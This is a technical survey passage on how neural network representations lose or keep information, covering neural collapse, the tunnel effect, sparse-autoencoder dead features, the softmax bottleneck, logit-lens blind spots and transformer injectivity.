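Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, looked for such variation by training networks on coarser labels. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. A ResNet-18 trained on these five labels for about 350 epochs made no errors on the training images. Its last layer showed the usual signs of collapse, with five tight clusters spread nearly evenly.

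If the last layer contained only the five labels, a probe would have to guess between the two original classes under each label, such as airplane and dog, and would score about 50 per cent on the ten classes. To see whether it contained more, Yang and colleagues took the training images' last-layer vectors and plotted each cluster in two dimensions with t-SNE, which keeps close neighbours close. They then used a clustering algorithm to split each plot into two groups, and trained a linear probe on the full vectors to predict which of the ten groups an image belonged to.

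On the CIFAR-10 test images, the probe reached over 93 per cent accuracy, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The researchers used the true labels only to match groups to class names, choosing the matching with the highest accuracy. Choosing the best matching couldn't raise accuracy from near 50 per cent to 93 per cent on 10,000 test images.

A t-SNE plot doesn't preserve distances, so Yang and colleagues measured the size of the remaining differences by computing the average squared distance between every two original classes. Airplanes were much closer to dogs than to classes from other pairs, as collapse predicts, but they were closer still to other airplanes. This pattern was still visible after 1,000 epochs.

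In ResNet-18, the grouping by original class appeared earlier in training than the grouping by label, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments with artificial languages. In those experiments, the grouping that appeared first weakened as training continued, so the grouping by original class in ResNet-18 might also fade with much longer training.

In a reverse experiment, Yang and colleagues split every CIFAR-10 class at random into two labels, so the network had to memorise an arbitrary division. Its vectors first formed ten clusters rather than twenty. At the end of training, the two halves of a class were still closer to each other than to other classes, though less so than earlier in training.

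### When the finer structure disappears

Randomly paired classes such as airplane and dog are easy to tell apart. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100's 20 official groups, each made up of five related classes, kept only some of the distinctions between classes in the same group. In one group of vehicles, it mixed bicycles with motorcycles but kept them separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. In a group of invertebrates, it mixed crabs with lobsters. When the 100 classes were instead merged into 20 groups at random, the original classes were much better separated.

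This evidence comes from t-SNE plots, which can show two classes as mixed even when a linear probe would separate them. It shows that similar classes end up closer together, but it doesn't show that the network has lost the information that distinguishes them.

The result also depends on architecture. DenseNet-121 gave results similar to ResNet-18's, but a VGG network, an older design without skip connections, did not. Its distances showed only the five merged labels, even early in training. Yang and colleagues call VGG a counterexample and do not explain why it differs. They judged it by average distances, which could miss a very small but consistent difference.

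They also prove that finer structure can arise in a simple case. The data come from four well-separated Gaussian clusters, two for each label, and the network has one hidden layer. After a certain number of training steps, the hidden vectors of two inputs from the same cluster are much closer than those of two inputs that share only a label. The proof covers an early stage of training, with the output weights fixed and an input dimension larger than the cube of the number of examples, so it doesn't show that the structure survives collapse.

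### Late layers and unfamiliar classes

The *Tunnel Effect* experiments suggest the opposite. Masarczyk and colleagues attached a linear probe to each layer of a trained image classifier and found that accuracy on the training task levelled off well before the last layer. They call the layers up to that point the extractor and the remaining layers the tunnel. The tunnel starts where a probe first reaches 95 per cent of the network's final accuracy. This is layer 7 of 19 in VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, layer 4 of 13 in a fully connected network, and layer 20 of 34 in ResNet-34. The starting point in ResNet-34 is uncertain, because a threshold of 98 per cent moves it to layer 29.

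In VGG-19's tunnel, the rank drops to about the number of classes, images of the same class move closer together, and the class averages move apart. The low rank appears within the first 75 training steps and lasts until training ends, so it doesn't require the long training usually associated with neural collapse.

To test the CIFAR-10 network on classes it wasn't trained on, the researchers kept it frozen and trained new linear probes for 30 epochs on ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most experiments, probe accuracy was highest at the last layer before the tunnel and then declined along with the rank. Probes for flowers, food, pets, scenes and house numbers showed a similar decline. The smallest decline was on STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10.

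ResNet-34 was a partial exception. Both the rank and the accuracy on unfamiliar classes jumped at layer 29, well inside the tunnel. Later layers can't add information about an image, so the network must still have carried information that the probes just before layer 29 missed. The skip connections may have carried it past the probed layers.

Masarczyk and colleagues also trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. A new probe at the end of the extractor reached 74 per cent accuracy on the first five classes. When the researchers passed the same features through the tunnel saved after the first task, a retrained classifier reached only 56 per cent, still far above the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

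These results show that rank and accuracy fall together, but not that one causes the other. In *Unpacking Softmax*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025) come closer to a causal test by changing how strongly a network compresses. They divided the class scores by a large number, called the temperature, before the softmax. This flattens the predicted probabilities, so the network needs larger scores to become confident. It gets them by stretching its vectors along a few directions that the weights of successive layers share. The stretching multiplies from layer to layer until these directions dominate.

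The table compares normal training with training that starts from small scores, which has the same effect as a high temperature. The last column gives the relative drop in accuracy on unfamiliar data from the best layer to the final one.

| Network and training data | Rank of class scores, normal → small | Drop on unfamiliar data, normal → small |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 9 → 9 | 29% → 54% |
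| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 99 → 72 | 16% → 51% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-100 | 99 → 27 | 5% → 50% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k | 947 → 128 | 5% → 22% |

Stronger compression made the late layers less useful for unfamiliar data in every case. In the CIFAR-10 network, the drop in usefulness nearly doubled while the rank of the scores stayed at 9, so the rank alone doesn't predict the size of the drop. In the other networks, the rank fell well below the neural collapse prediction of one less than the number of classes.

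### How general the effect is

In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effect extends beyond small images like CIFAR's, which are 32 pixels wide. They trained 64 networks from the VGG, ResNet and vision transformer families, mostly on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and then fitted 8,604 linear probes. For each network and unfamiliar dataset, they divided the probe accuracy at the second-to-last layer by the accuracy at the best layer. A ratio of 100 per cent means that the late layers did not reduce accuracy.

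By this measure, 39 of the 64 networks had a strong tunnel, with less than 80 per cent retained, and 4 had practically none. All the networks trained on CIFAR had one. Several choices changed its strength:

- Training on randomly cropped and flipped images raised the average from 64 to 78 per cent.
- Extending a VGG-style network from 11 to 17 layers lowered it from 89 to 69 per cent.
- Removing two early pooling steps, which shrink the image, raised it from 65 to 84 per cent in networks trained on 32-pixel images.
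- Dividing the same 10,000 training images into more classes greatly weakened the tunnel, whereas adding images per class had little effect.

Higher resolution also shortened the tunnel. In a 17-layer VGG-style network, the tunnel began at layer 9 after training on 32-pixel images, but at layer 13 after training on 224-pixel images. In the 32-pixel version, accuracy on the training task first reached 95 per cent of its final value at layer 14, so the original definition would have placed the start of the tunnel five layers too late.

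Harun and colleagues also tested eight widely used models pretrained on the full ImageNet-1k. Most had no tunnel, and the two ResNet-50 models had a weak one. The experiment with two successive tasks also gave a different result. In a ResNet-18 trained on one half of ImageNet-100 and then the other, accuracy on the first half recovered better with the tunnel (51 per cent) than without it (46 per cent).

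Newer models have a milder version of the problem. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, ran more than 144,000 probes on vision and language transformers. The vision part covered 15 models and 18 datasets. For the four models with 307 million parameters, probes at the best location beat probes on the final residual stream by 1.7 to 4.4 percentage points on average. The gain was near zero on many easy datasets but 4 to 8 points on Quickdraw, a collection of rough drawings. More severe corruption of the test images increased the gain and moved the best layer earlier.

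Depth explains only part of this gain, since choosing the best layer of the residual stream recovered 32 per cent of it on average. The best place to probe was most often inside a feed-forward block, just after its nonlinearity. Vectors there usually have more entries than the residual stream, which gives a linear probe more features to use, so a gain from probing there doesn't mean that the final residual stream had lost the information.

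### Reconciling the two findings

The two findings concern different distinctions. The ResNet-18 trained on merged labels had to learn to recognise both airplanes and dogs, but not to tell them apart. To group them together while excluding cats and ships, it probably needed some features specific to airplanes and others specific to dogs. Small differences between those features could survive in the shared cluster. Bicycles and motorcycles can share more features, so less difference would remain. Nothing in training encouraged the network to develop features for a class it never saw, or to preserve any that happened to arise in its early layers.

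This explanation is an inference. It fits the mixing of similar CIFAR-100 classes, the small decline on STL-10 and the benefit of training with more classes, but none of these experiments measured both kinds of distinction in the same network. A direct test would be to train a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels, then probe every layer for the ten original classes and for ten unfamiliar ones.

Architecture is another possible explanation. ResNet and DenseNet, which kept the merged classes apart, both carry the outputs of earlier layers forward. VGG does not, and it has a longer tunnel than ResNet. When Masarczyk and colleagues removed the skip connections from ResNets, the decline on unfamiliar classes worsened. But ordinary ResNets also showed a decline, so architecture can't be the whole explanation.

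Masarczyk and colleagues' numerical rank leaves out directions with less than 0.001 of the largest variance, which also makes the findings easier to reconcile. Suppose the vectors have a standard deviation of 1 along their main direction and 0.02 along a second direction, which comes from the difference between airplanes and dogs. The second direction has 0.0004 of the largest variance, so it doesn't count towards the rank. But if airplanes vary among themselves by only 0.002 in that direction, a linear probe can still separate them from dogs.

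A fall in probe accuracy does not prove that information is gone. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites the argument that a weak probe underestimates what a layer contains. Distinctions the network never needed may weaken until no practical probe can recover them, but the experiments show only that linear probes recover them less well.

### Splitting merged concepts at an earlier layer

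If a late layer has merged two features, an analyst can look for them further back. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, built this step into a method that explains image classifiers through recurring visual elements, which they call concepts. The method first cuts the images that a network assigns to one class into smaller crops and records their activations at a late layer. It then approximates the matrix of activations A, which has one row per crop, as

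A ≈ UWᵀ

where no entry of U or W is negative. Each column of W is a direction that represents one concept, and each row of U lists how strongly the concepts appear in one crop.

A concept at a late layer may combine several things, and Fel and colleagues attribute this to neural collapse. To split the concept into narrower sub-concepts, their method takes the 10 per cent of crops in which it is strongest, records their activations at an earlier layer, and factorises those activations in the same way.

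The researchers tested this step on 36 machine-learning experts and 37 non-experts. In the first test, participants saw five crops and had to find the one from a different concept. Splitting concepts raised the experts' accuracy from 70 to 75 per cent and the non-experts' from 61 to 67 per cent, but only the non-experts' gain was statistically significant. In the second test, participants chose whether a crop fitted better with the original concept or the sub-concept. Both groups chose the sub-concept about 75 per cent of the time.

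The second result is weaker than it looks, because a narrower group may seem a better fit whichever layer the split comes from. Comparing against concepts split again at the same late layer would have shown whether going back a layer matters.

If the late layer has completely merged two features, the layers after it can't treat them differently. Splitting them into sub-concepts then shows what the network distinguished earlier, and perhaps how it reached its decision, but not a difference that affected the output. CRAFT partly addresses this by varying each concept's strength and measuring how much the output changes.

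### Prototypes that cannot coincide

Another response is to change the network so that its explanations keep several distinct parts. A prototype network classifies an image by comparing patches of it with learned vectors called prototypes, several for each class, and the matches serve as the explanation. Ideally, one prototype for a bird species matches the head and another matches the wing, but the prototypes of a class often become nearly identical and all match the same region.

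Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, blame neural collapse. They argue that if every patch from a class converges on the class average, every prototype of that class will converge on it too. Their remedy is to require the prototypes of each class to be mutually perpendicular and of length 1. The score of a class is

Σₖ σₖ · max (uₖ · f)²

where uₖ is the k-th prototype, σₖ is its learned weight and the maximum is over all patch vectors f in the image. A penalty drives unneeded weights to exactly zero. Two further penalties push each prototype to respond to a small region and different prototypes to respond to different regions.

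On CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, the method reached 88.4 per cent accuracy with a ResNet-50. The best earlier prototype network in the comparison reached 86.6 per cent, and a strong classifier without built-in explanations reached 89.2 per cent. The method also scored highest for consistency, which measures whether a prototype matches the same part in different images. Without the perpendicularity requirement, accuracy fell to 85.2 per cent and consistency fell from 76.8 to 65.0.

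The requirement clearly helps, but the explanation based on neural collapse is doubtful. Neural collapse concerns one vector per image, so it doesn't imply that the patches become alike. If all patches were identical, perpendicular prototypes wouldn't help, because each would respond equally to every patch and couldn't locate a part. The patches in these networks must therefore have kept some variety, perhaps because the new scoring rule encouraged it during training. Jia and colleagues compare accuracy and the quality of explanations, but these comparisons don't show how much within-class variation survived.

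Perpendicular prototypes also don't guarantee an explanation with several parts, because the penalty on the weights can switch off all but one. In the trained networks, however, most bird images activated three prototypes and most car images activated four.

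## Attention heads and output layers narrower than what passes through them

Neural collapse comes from training, but some limits on rank come from a network's design. A linear map that passes its input through k numbers can produce at most k independent directions, whatever its weights. Each attention head in a transformer has such a bottleneck, and so does the output layer, which computes a score for every token in the vocabulary from a much shorter vector.

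### What one attention head can carry

An attention head averages value vectors and maps the result back into the residual stream. In Llama 2 7B, the stream has 4,096 dimensions and each layer has 32 heads, which leaves 128 dimensions per head (Cancedda, 2024, *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*). Everything a given head adds to the stream, for any text, therefore lies in one fixed 128-dimensional subspace.

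The head's input is equally narrow. Its value matrix has a null space of at least 3,968 dimensions, so if two tokens differ only in those dimensions, the head copies the same content from both. Other heads may still detect the difference, which remains in each token's own residual stream.

Together, the 32 heads could cover all 4,096 dimensions. In the 70B version, 64 heads share eight value matrices, so each layer computes only 8 × 128 = 1,024 value entries from a token's 8,192-dimensional vector.

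### Attention outputs fill only part of the stream

Trained attention layers use fewer directions than their design allows. Wang and colleagues measured the combined output of all heads in a layer in the same way as the residual stream, centring the vectors and using unsquared singular values. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. Setting the vectors to zero raises the model's loss, and the last row gives the share of dimensions that is enough to undo 99 per cent of that rise.

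| | Attention output | Feed-forward output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, as a share of dimensions | about 60% | about 90% | about 90% |
| Singular values above 1% of the largest | 74.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Dimensions that recover 99% of the loss | 39.1% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

Attention outputs also had the lowest effective rank in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues wrote the attention output as O = ZW, where Z contains the outputs of all heads side by side and W maps them into the stream. The variance of O along a unit direction e is

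Var(Oe) = ‖We‖² · Var(Zv), with v = We/‖We‖

The first factor depends only on the weights and the second on the heads' activity. For the weakest directions, most of the decline came from the weights. Wang and colleagues suggest that the heads write to overlapping subspaces, so their dimensions don't add up to the full 4,096.

An effective rank of 60 per cent is still about 2,460 dimensions, 19 times what one head can write. It also describes only what one layer adds to the stream, and the stream can keep a much higher rank.

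### Sparse autoencoders and dead features

The geometry of attention outputs matters for sparse autoencoders, which try to break a network's vectors into interpretable parts. A network may represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder therefore learns a dictionary of many more directions, called features, and reconstructs each vector from a few of them. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, write a common version as

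z = TopK(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)
x̂ = W_decᵀz + b

where x is the network's vector, x̂ is its reconstruction and b is a learned offset. TopK sets negative scores to zero, along with all but the k largest. Ideally, each feature that remains active corresponds to one concept.

A feature that never activates is dead. It receives no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it usually stays dead. If 70 per cent of a 32,000-feature dictionary is dead, the dictionary can represent at most 9,600 concepts. A concept's absence from the dictionary is then poor evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

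Wang and colleagues found that published autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B had more dead features where the effective rank was lower, which was the case for attention outputs in every layer and for feed-forward outputs in the last two. They attribute the dead features to a mismatch between randomly placed features and the directions in which the vectors vary. If the vectors have a standard deviation of 10 along a few directions and 0.1 along the others, features aligned with the strong directions get the highest scores on almost every input, and the remaining features never reach the top k.

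Their remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, finds the leading principal components of the activations and projects every feature onto them before training. This left almost no dead features out of 32,768, but many still died when there were a million. The researchers also had to switch from Adam, which can keep moving an inactive feature using old gradients, to SparseAdam, which updates only features with a current gradient. Together, the two changes cut dead features from 87 per cent to below 1 per cent.

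It is also unclear why the projection works, and Wang and colleagues leave the question open. If the centred vectors lay entirely within the chosen subspace, the part of a feature outside it would contribute nothing to the feature's score, so removing that part would not change which features activate at the start. The projection could still help later, because active features would no longer add errors outside the subspace to the reconstruction.

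Simon and colleagues blame an offset instead. They split a feature's initial score into two terms:

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

where w is the feature's encoder direction and μ is the mean vector. If one coordinate of x is always about 1,000, a weight of +0.01 adds 10 to every score and a weight of −0.01 subtracts 10. When the other coordinates contribute only about 1, the first feature is always positive and the second never is.

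The severity of the offset is γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For roughly Gaussian data, the share of features whose scores are negative on every input is

Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 for 100,000 inputs. This is almost zero at γ = 1, 20 per cent at γ = 5 and 39 per cent at γ = 15. Competition for the top k raises it much further. If only 64 of 8,192 features may activate per input, a similar formula gives 98 per cent at γ = 15.

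Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the share of features that started out dead because of competition. Subtracting the mean is a more direct test, and it reduced initial deaths from 98 per cent to under 5 per cent in AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures, and from 83 per cent to almost zero in ESM3, a protein language model. Some deaths remained in a few layers where variance was concentrated in a few directions. Rescaling all directions to equal variance removed those deaths.

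The two accounts correspond to the two kinds of anisotropy, a shared offset and concentrated variance, and both can cause dead features. The evidence for the offset is stronger because Simon and colleagues manipulated it directly, but their worst cases were mostly protein and vision models. They could train autoencoders without dead features on every language model they tested. Wang and colleagues' figure of 87 per cent dead features, by contrast, comes from a much larger dictionary for one language model's attention outputs.

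The projection might work partly by removing an offset. A coordinate with a large mean and little variation contributes little to the leading principal components of centred data, so projecting onto them would remove most of a feature's weight on that coordinate. Comparing this projection with mean subtraction on the same attention outputs would help separate the explanations.

### The softmax bottleneck

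At the output layer, the final vector of width d meets a vocabulary that is usually far larger. Let H contain one final vector per context and W one output vector per token. The table of scores is L, and P contains the probabilities after the softmax. Then

L = HWᵀ, so rank(L) ≤ d
log P = L − z1ᵀ
rank(log P) ≤ d + 1

The first line holds because H has only d columns. In the second line, z lists the normalising constants that the softmax subtracts, one from each row, and 1 is a vector of ones. Subtracting these constants raises the rank by at most one, which gives the third line.

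Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) showed in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* that if the true log-probabilities of a language have a rank above d + 1, the model must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context, however good its other layers are. They conjectured that natural language has such a high rank, but nobody can check this directly because the true probabilities are unknown.

Their experiments gave indirect support. On a news corpus with a vocabulary of 10,000, a recurrent network of width 400 produced a table of log-probabilities with rank 400. Averaging the probabilities from 15 softmaxes raised the rank to 9,981, because the logarithm of an average does not have the same rank limit. Going from 3 softmaxes to 15 also lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 58.6 to 56.0. In models that predict single characters, where the vocabulary is too small to create a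 bottleneck, averaging did not help.

The limit on rank doesn't stop a model from predicting the most likely token correctly. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that two dimensions are enough to give that token the right probability, to any precision, in every context. For example, if all the output vectors lie on a circle, a final vector that points at one of them gives that token the highest score, and lengthening the final vector raises the token's probability smoothly from 1/V towards 1, where V is the vocabulary size. With 50,000 evenly spaced tokens, however, the final vector would need a length in the hundreds of millions to separate neighbours clearly.

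Output layers of realistic width allow much more. In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) prove that even a random output matrix can produce accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of the most likely tokens. They question whether the bottleneck significantly limits large language models.

### The rank of outputs across many prompts

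The softmax bottleneck concerns only the next token. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) studies a matrix of scores for tokens further ahead. Each row is an opening text, and each column pairs a continuation with a candidate for the token after it. The entry is the score the model gives that token after reading the opening and the continuation. The output layer limits the rank to d for one continuation, but to a thousand times d for a thousand continuations, so it no longer forces the matrix to have low rank.

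The experiment used up to 10,000 openings and 10,000 continuations, with 50 likely tokens for each continuation. In OLMo-7b, an open language model, the i-th singular value of the resulting matrix was roughly proportional to i^(−0.536). The squared singular values have a finite sum only if the exponent exceeds 0.5, in which case a fixed number of directions captures any given share of that sum, however large the matrix becomes. The smaller OLMo-1b had an exponent of 0.374 before training, so training creates this structure.

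An exponent of 0.536 is only just above the threshold, which makes the guarantee weak for very large matrices. If the same decay continued without end, accounting for half of the sum of squares would take about 8,600 directions, and accounting for 90 per cent would take about 40 trillion. The finding is better understood as a regular decline in the importance of successive directions than as a small, fixed number of important ones. Golowich and colleagues also replaced the continuations with shuffled, meaningless tokens and found that linear relationships between openings largely persisted, which shows that some of the structure comes from the openings themselves.

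### The output layer as a bottleneck for gradients

During training, the gradient of the loss passes backward through the output layer. This gradient, g, has one entry per vocabulary token, but the final vector receives Wᵀg, which has only d entries. Any part of g in the null space of Wᵀ is lost. Godey and Artzi measured this part in five model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, and found that it had 95 to 99 per cent of the gradient's norm.

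Although the lost part of the gradient has 95 to 99 per cent of the original length, the surviving part still has 14 to 31 per cent, because the two parts are perpendicular and it is their squared lengths that add up. The earlier layers couldn't have used the lost part directly, since changing the final vector can't move the scores in those directions while the output weights W stay fixed. The output weights receive their gradient before this compression.

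To test whether the bottleneck slows learning, Godey and Artzi trained eight models with about 2 billion parameters each and the same transformer layers, but with output matrices limited to ranks from 32 to 4,096. The rank-4,096 model needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the rank-32 model reached after 11 billion, a sixteenfold difference. A lower rank also restricts which probabilities a model can express, so this experiment doesn't isolate the bottleneck's effect on the gradient.

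A second experiment used an artificial language in which every sequence repeats a single symbol. Two dimensions are enough to express this language, yet a model of width 576 learned it less and less well as the vocabulary grew from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. With the largest vocabularies, none of the learning rates tested worked properly. But the amount of training text stayed the same, so each symbol appeared about 40,000 times with the smallest vocabulary and only about 300 times with the largest, which could explain part of the failure.

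### What the logit lens leaves out

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, uses the output layer as an inspection tool. It applies the final normalisation and the output matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer:

scores at layer ℓ = W · Norm(h_ℓ)

The result is a ranking of tokens, as if the model had stopped at that layer. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, this assumes the intermediate vector is already in the format the output layer requires.

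The output matrix responds to some directions far more strongly than others. If a direction has a singular value near zero, a change along it barely affects the scores, but an attention head or feed-forward block can still respond to it strongly. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues found about a dozen such directions among the 768 in GPT-2 Small (*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, 2024). Some neurons in the last layer, which regulate the model's confidence through the final normalisation, write almost only to those directions.

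Suppose the scores depend only on the first of two coordinates. Dividing the vector (3, 0) by its length leaves 1 in that coordinate. If a neuron adds 4 to the second coordinate, the vector becomes (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by that length leaves 0.6 in the first coordinate. Every difference between scores shrinks by 40 per cent, so the model is less confident but ranks the tokens in the same order. Projecting the neuron's output through W would show almost no effect. When Stolfo and colleagues kept the normalisation's divisor fixed, much of these neurons' effect on the loss disappeared, while the effect of 100 randomly chosen neurons did not change significantly.

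Earlier layers use weak output directions for attention sinks. In Llama 2 13B, Cancedda found that the massive activation behind the first token's attention sink lies almost entirely within the 5 per cent of directions to which the output matrix responds least. Removing these directions after the early layers raised the loss sharply. Removing a different 25 per cent of directions after layer 12, while keeping the weakest ones, raised it only from 2.47 to 2.74.

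When Cancedda swapped the contents of the weakest directions between texts, leaving the first token intact, loss did not rise sharply. Removing those contents from the first token alone was enough to cause the sharp rise. Most of what matters in these directions therefore seems to be the attention sink, not information about a particular text, so the rise in loss doesn't show that the model hides reasoning there.

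The lens can also miss information in directions the output layer responds to, if those directions don't favour the relevant tokens. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, studied how models count items in a text. In Qwen3-8B, linear probes predicted the count almost perfectly, but the directions they used had a cosine of at most 0.032 with the output vectors for digits, compared with about 0.016 typically for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. On one counting task, the lens at the last layer gave the correct digit a median rank of about 55,000 in a vocabulary of 152,000.

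Retraining only the nine digit vectors raised accuracy from 14 to 61 per cent when the model had to choose between digits, but accuracy was zero when the model generated text freely. Small changes to the query and value weights raised accuracy in free generation to 83 per cent. The main probes averaged over the tokens that named the counted items, whereas the output layer reads the last token. Some of the gap may therefore exist because attention had not moved the information to the last token, and not only because of the information's direction.

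Other directions affect a model's output without representing any particular answer. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, computed the average difference between a model's vectors with and without worked examples of a task, such as forming the past tense. Adding this difference to the stream made the model perform the task on new words. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, this worked even though the logit lens found almost no correct answers at any layer without the added vector. This may be because later layers compute the answer only after the vector is added.

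A tuned lens can correct some differences in format. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the usual version, which applies a learned linear map and offset at each layer before the output matrix. Nadaf used a simpler one that could only rescale and shift each coordinate, so it could not have corrected a rotation. It closed 1 of 14 gaps between steering and reading. Small nonlinear probes recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases where the ordinary lens had failed, so in those 5 the information was present before steering and the lens had missed it.

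## Whether low rank destroys information or only shrinks it

The logit lens can miss information that a vector still contains. A more pessimistic argument holds that low rank removes the information itself:

1. No later layer can restore what an earlier layer has lost.
2. A layer whose representations have low rank has lost information.
3. So anyone who inspects the network from that layer onwards comes too late.

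The first step rests on the data processing inequality. For a representation T, any function f and any property Y of the input,

I(f(T); Y) ≤ I(T; Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The reason is simple. Whatever someone can work out from f(T), they can also work out from T, by applying f first.

The inequality applies to everything a layer passes on, including through skip connections, and not to each vector separately. In a later layer, attention can add information from other tokens to the last token's vector.

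A layer can reduce rank without destroying information. Suppose an input consists of two yes-or-no facts, a and b, each 0 or 1, and a layer stores them as one number, x = a + 0.1b. The four possible inputs, which were the corners of a square, now lie on a line at 0, 0.1, 1 and 1.1. The rank of the centred sample matrix has fallen from 2 to 1, yet x still determines both facts. A layer that stored only a would also have rank 1 but would erase b.

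*Learning to Compress* argues that networks that lower the rank of their representations also reduce the representations' mutual information with the input. Its mathematical argument uses a Gaussian input X that becomes AX + η, where A is a matrix and η is random noise. The noise limits how much information each dimension can carry. A Gaussian signal with standard deviation s, under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, carries ½ log₂(1 + s²/σ²) bits. That is 3.3 bits if the signal is ten times as large as the noise, and 0.007 bits if it is a tenth as large.

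The experiments that connected rank to information used networks that add noise by design. Experiments on ordinary networks measured only the rank. A language model normally adds no noise while it processes a prompt, so rounding is the main limit on how much information one dimension can carry.

### Why different prompts get different vectors

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that text-generating transformers almost surely keep different prompts apart. Let r(s; θ) be the last token's final vector for prompt s and parameters θ. For two different prompts s and s′, define

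h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide at any parameter setting where h is zero.

The components of these models are real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near every point, so h is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, such as isolated points or curves. For example, if a model with one parameter mapped two prompts to θ² and 2θ, they would collide only at θ = 0 and θ = 2. A single parameter setting that separates two prompts therefore proves that they collide only on a set of measure zero. Nikolaou and colleagues construct such a setting for every pair of prompts. If the prompts first differ at an early position, for instance, they make the last token attend almost entirely to that position.

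Random initialisation has zero probability of landing on a set of measure zero. Gradient descent can reshape the distribution of parameters, but it can't give such a set positive probability. Since there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, all of them have distinct vectors with probability one after any finite number of training steps.

The proof requires smooth activation functions, a continuous random initialisation and gradient descent with step sizes below 1. All 18 models in the researchers' survey use suitable activation functions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) reports that the result also holds for every layer and for an idealised form of the Adam optimiser. But the proof doesn't cover gradient clipping or low-precision updates, which developers of large models commonly use.

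*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension from hidden vectors to output probabilities. So the output layer's limit on the rank of the score table doesn't by itself make two prompts produce the same probabilities.

The theorem sets no minimum distance between vectors, so the vectors for two prompts could be 10⁻⁵⁰ apart and still count as distinct. The theorem also covers untrained networks, so distinct vectors are not evidence that a model has learned anything.

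Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions using 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and other text. They compared the last-token vectors of all 5 billion pairs and found no collision in any of the six models tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last, far above their collision threshold of 0.000001. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model. Still, a finite test can't establish that collisions never occur, as *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) says of a similar check.

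Nikolaou and colleagues appended 1,000 different tokens to each of 100 prompts in GPT-2 Small. At every layer, they estimated how many dimensions the resulting vectors occupied and measured the smallest distance between them. That distance tended to be larger in layers with fewer dimensions (correlation −0.60), the opposite of what loss through compression would suggest. However, GPT-2's vectors also grow longer with depth, which could explain the larger distances. In Llama and Qwen models, von Strauss found that separation divided by the vectors' average length stayed roughly constant across layers.

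### When rounding merges vectors

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so vectors that differ in theory can be identical in memory. In the example x = a + 0.1b, rounding to the nearest 0.5 erases b because 0.1 becomes 0 and 1.1 becomes 1.

Some prompts produce vectors close enough for this to happen. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, compare a prompt with a copy that repeats the last token once more. If the effect of position fades with distance, the final vectors of the two prompts become arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer.

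For example, suppose a prompt consists of one 0 followed by n ones, and the last token attends equally to every token. The average is n/(n + 1), and an extra 1 raises it by 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). With 50 and 51 ones, the averages are 0.98039 and 0.98077. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits, in which values between 0.5 and 1 lie 1/256 apart. Both averages round to 0.98047, so it is impossible to tell from the rounded average which prompt was longer.

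Barbero and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 7B. When they asked it to count a row of about 50 ones, adding another 1 changed the final representation by little more than the rounding error. With varied digits, the difference shrank more slowly. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the representations well apart.

These findings are compatible with the theorem, because 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) is above zero for every n. The closest pairs that Nikolaou and colleagues examined had a similar form. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B, they were nearly identical pieces of code, one ending in extra line breaks, but their final vectors were still 1.1 to 1.3 apart.

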